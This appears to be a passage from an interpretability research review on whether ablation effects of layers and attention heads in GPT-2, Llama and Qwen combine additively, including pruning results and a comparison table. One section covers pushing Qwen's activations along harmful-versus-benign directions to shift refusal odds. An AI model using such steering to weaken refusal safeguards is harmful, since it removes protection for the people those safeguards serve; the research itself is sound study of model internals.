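The positive interaction between layers 2 and 3 is particularly informative because layer 3 also uses layer 2's output, which should make the interaction negative. If Vaidyanathan and colleagues are right, the overlap between the layers must outweigh that dependence. Layer normalization could also produce some of the positive interaction, and repeating the ablations with its divisors fixed would test this. Hanna and colleagues did not ablate combinations of layers, so there are no earlier pair measurements to compare with these.

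### Attention heads in Llama

In the largest study of interactions between heads, Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to search Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three layers at a time, measuring accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Interactions accounted for 20% of the fitted variance in the first three layers and 49% in the last three. The increase came mostly from interactions between heads in the same layer.

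An interaction can be large even when it accounts for only 20% of the variance. The same calculation for the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers, with each whole group removed half the time, also attributes 20% of the variance to their interaction. Yet removing the Negative Name Movers makes the Name Movers seven times as important.

Butler and colleagues tested whether interactions are useful for pruning, which here means choosing heads to remove permanently while keeping accuracy high. They searched for the set of heads that ProxySPEX predicted would be most accurate, then tested it on the remaining 111 questions. The table shows the accuracy improvements marked on their chart. The baseline is probably an additive lasso model, though the chart's labels do not specify it.

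| Heads kept | Layers 1–3 | Layers 14–16 | Layers 30–32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| 66% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| 83% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

ProxySPEX also did better than choosing the most accurate of 5,000 random sets. But each question counts for 0.9 percentage points, so several of these gains amount to only a few questions, and the results have no error intervals. The consistent direction of the gains is more persuasive than the size of most of them. Butler and colleagues' December 2025 conference poster repeats these shares and gains, so it adds no independent evidence.

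The pruning gains are smallest in the last three layers, where interactions account for the largest share of the variance. This can happen because the share is a proportion. If removing heads in the last layers barely changes accuracy, even half of the variance may be very little. The share therefore shows how an additive model's fit would vary across layers, but not where interactions affect accuracy most.

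### Pushing Qwen towards or away from refusal

Erramilli found no need for interaction terms in a test on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but the test did not remove any components. For each of eight layers, Erramilli computed a direction that separates the model's activations on harmful prompts from those on benign ones. Erramilli then pushed the activations along several of these directions at once and compared the log probabilities of four openings that refuse a request with those of four that comply.

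The fit used pushes at half and full strength, and the test used 128 new combinations at three-quarters strength on 224 new prompts. The table compares a rescaled additive model with one that also includes the 28 products of pairs of layers.

| Model | Fitted parameters | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 20 | 0.003790 | 0.9829 |
| With pairs | 48 | 0.003801 | 0.9835 |

The pair terms changed the average error by less than 1%, although the uncertainty does not quite rule out a worthwhile improvement.

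The pushes also had little effect. The typical squared error and the R² imply that the responses had a standard deviation of about 0.036. If the measure is an ordinary difference in log probability, a typical push changed the odds of refusing by less than 4%. Any smooth model is close to additive when the changes are small enough, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of ablating the layers completely.

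### Where additive models worked and where they failed

The five sets of results below differ in almost every aspect of their design.

| Model and task | Intervention | Output measure | How the additive model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI groups | Mean ablation of up to 13 heads | Logit difference | R² of 0.752, or 0.907 with three interactions |
| GPT-2 small, IOI circuit and other heads | Resample ablation of all 144 heads | Logit difference | Predicts damage of 6.19; actual damage is 3.68 |
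| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | Mean ablation of MLP layers 1 and 2 | Logit difference | Predicts 0.89; actual damage is 1.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, history questions | Zero ablation of about 48 heads, with rescaling | Accuracy | Single heads account for 51–80% of fitted variance |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, refusal | Pushes in up to eight layers | Difference in log probability | R² of 0.983 |

The effect of scale on additivity is unknown, because no study in the table tests a small and a large model on the same task with the same intervention. The last row does not establish that larger models are more additive, since Qwen and Llama are similar in size and interactions were substantial in Llama.

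The size of the intervention may be a better explanation. The pushes in Qwen had tiny effects, while the IOI ablations changed the logit difference by whole units. But large interventions do not always make interactions important. In the small transformer that Erramilli trained on artificial sequences, a rescaled additive model did about equally well with smaller and larger interventions (R² of 0.963 and 0.960).

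The choice of components probably also matters. Erramilli chose the IOI groups because earlier work had shown that some of them compensate for or oppose others. The Qwen directions all represent the same contrast between harmful and benign prompts, so pushes in different layers may add to the same signal. A random set of heads in Qwen might behave differently.

In Llama, the dense masks, the rescaling of the remaining heads and the use of accuracy as the metric could all have made interactions look larger, as explained earlier. Repeating the measurement on the same masks with a logit difference and no rescaling would show how much of the 20% to 49% comes from the rescaling and the metric.

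Interactions between a head and the MLP in its layer can matter too. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* found no reliable threshold for ignoring them.

Evidence from other models supports the general finding that a head's effect depends on the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared removing heads with restoring them in several GPT-2 and Pythia models, and in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Gong and colleagues looked for backups in eight models besides GPT-2 small. Neither study repeated the IOI group measurements in a larger model, so it is unclear whether copy suppression would still produce the largest interaction there.
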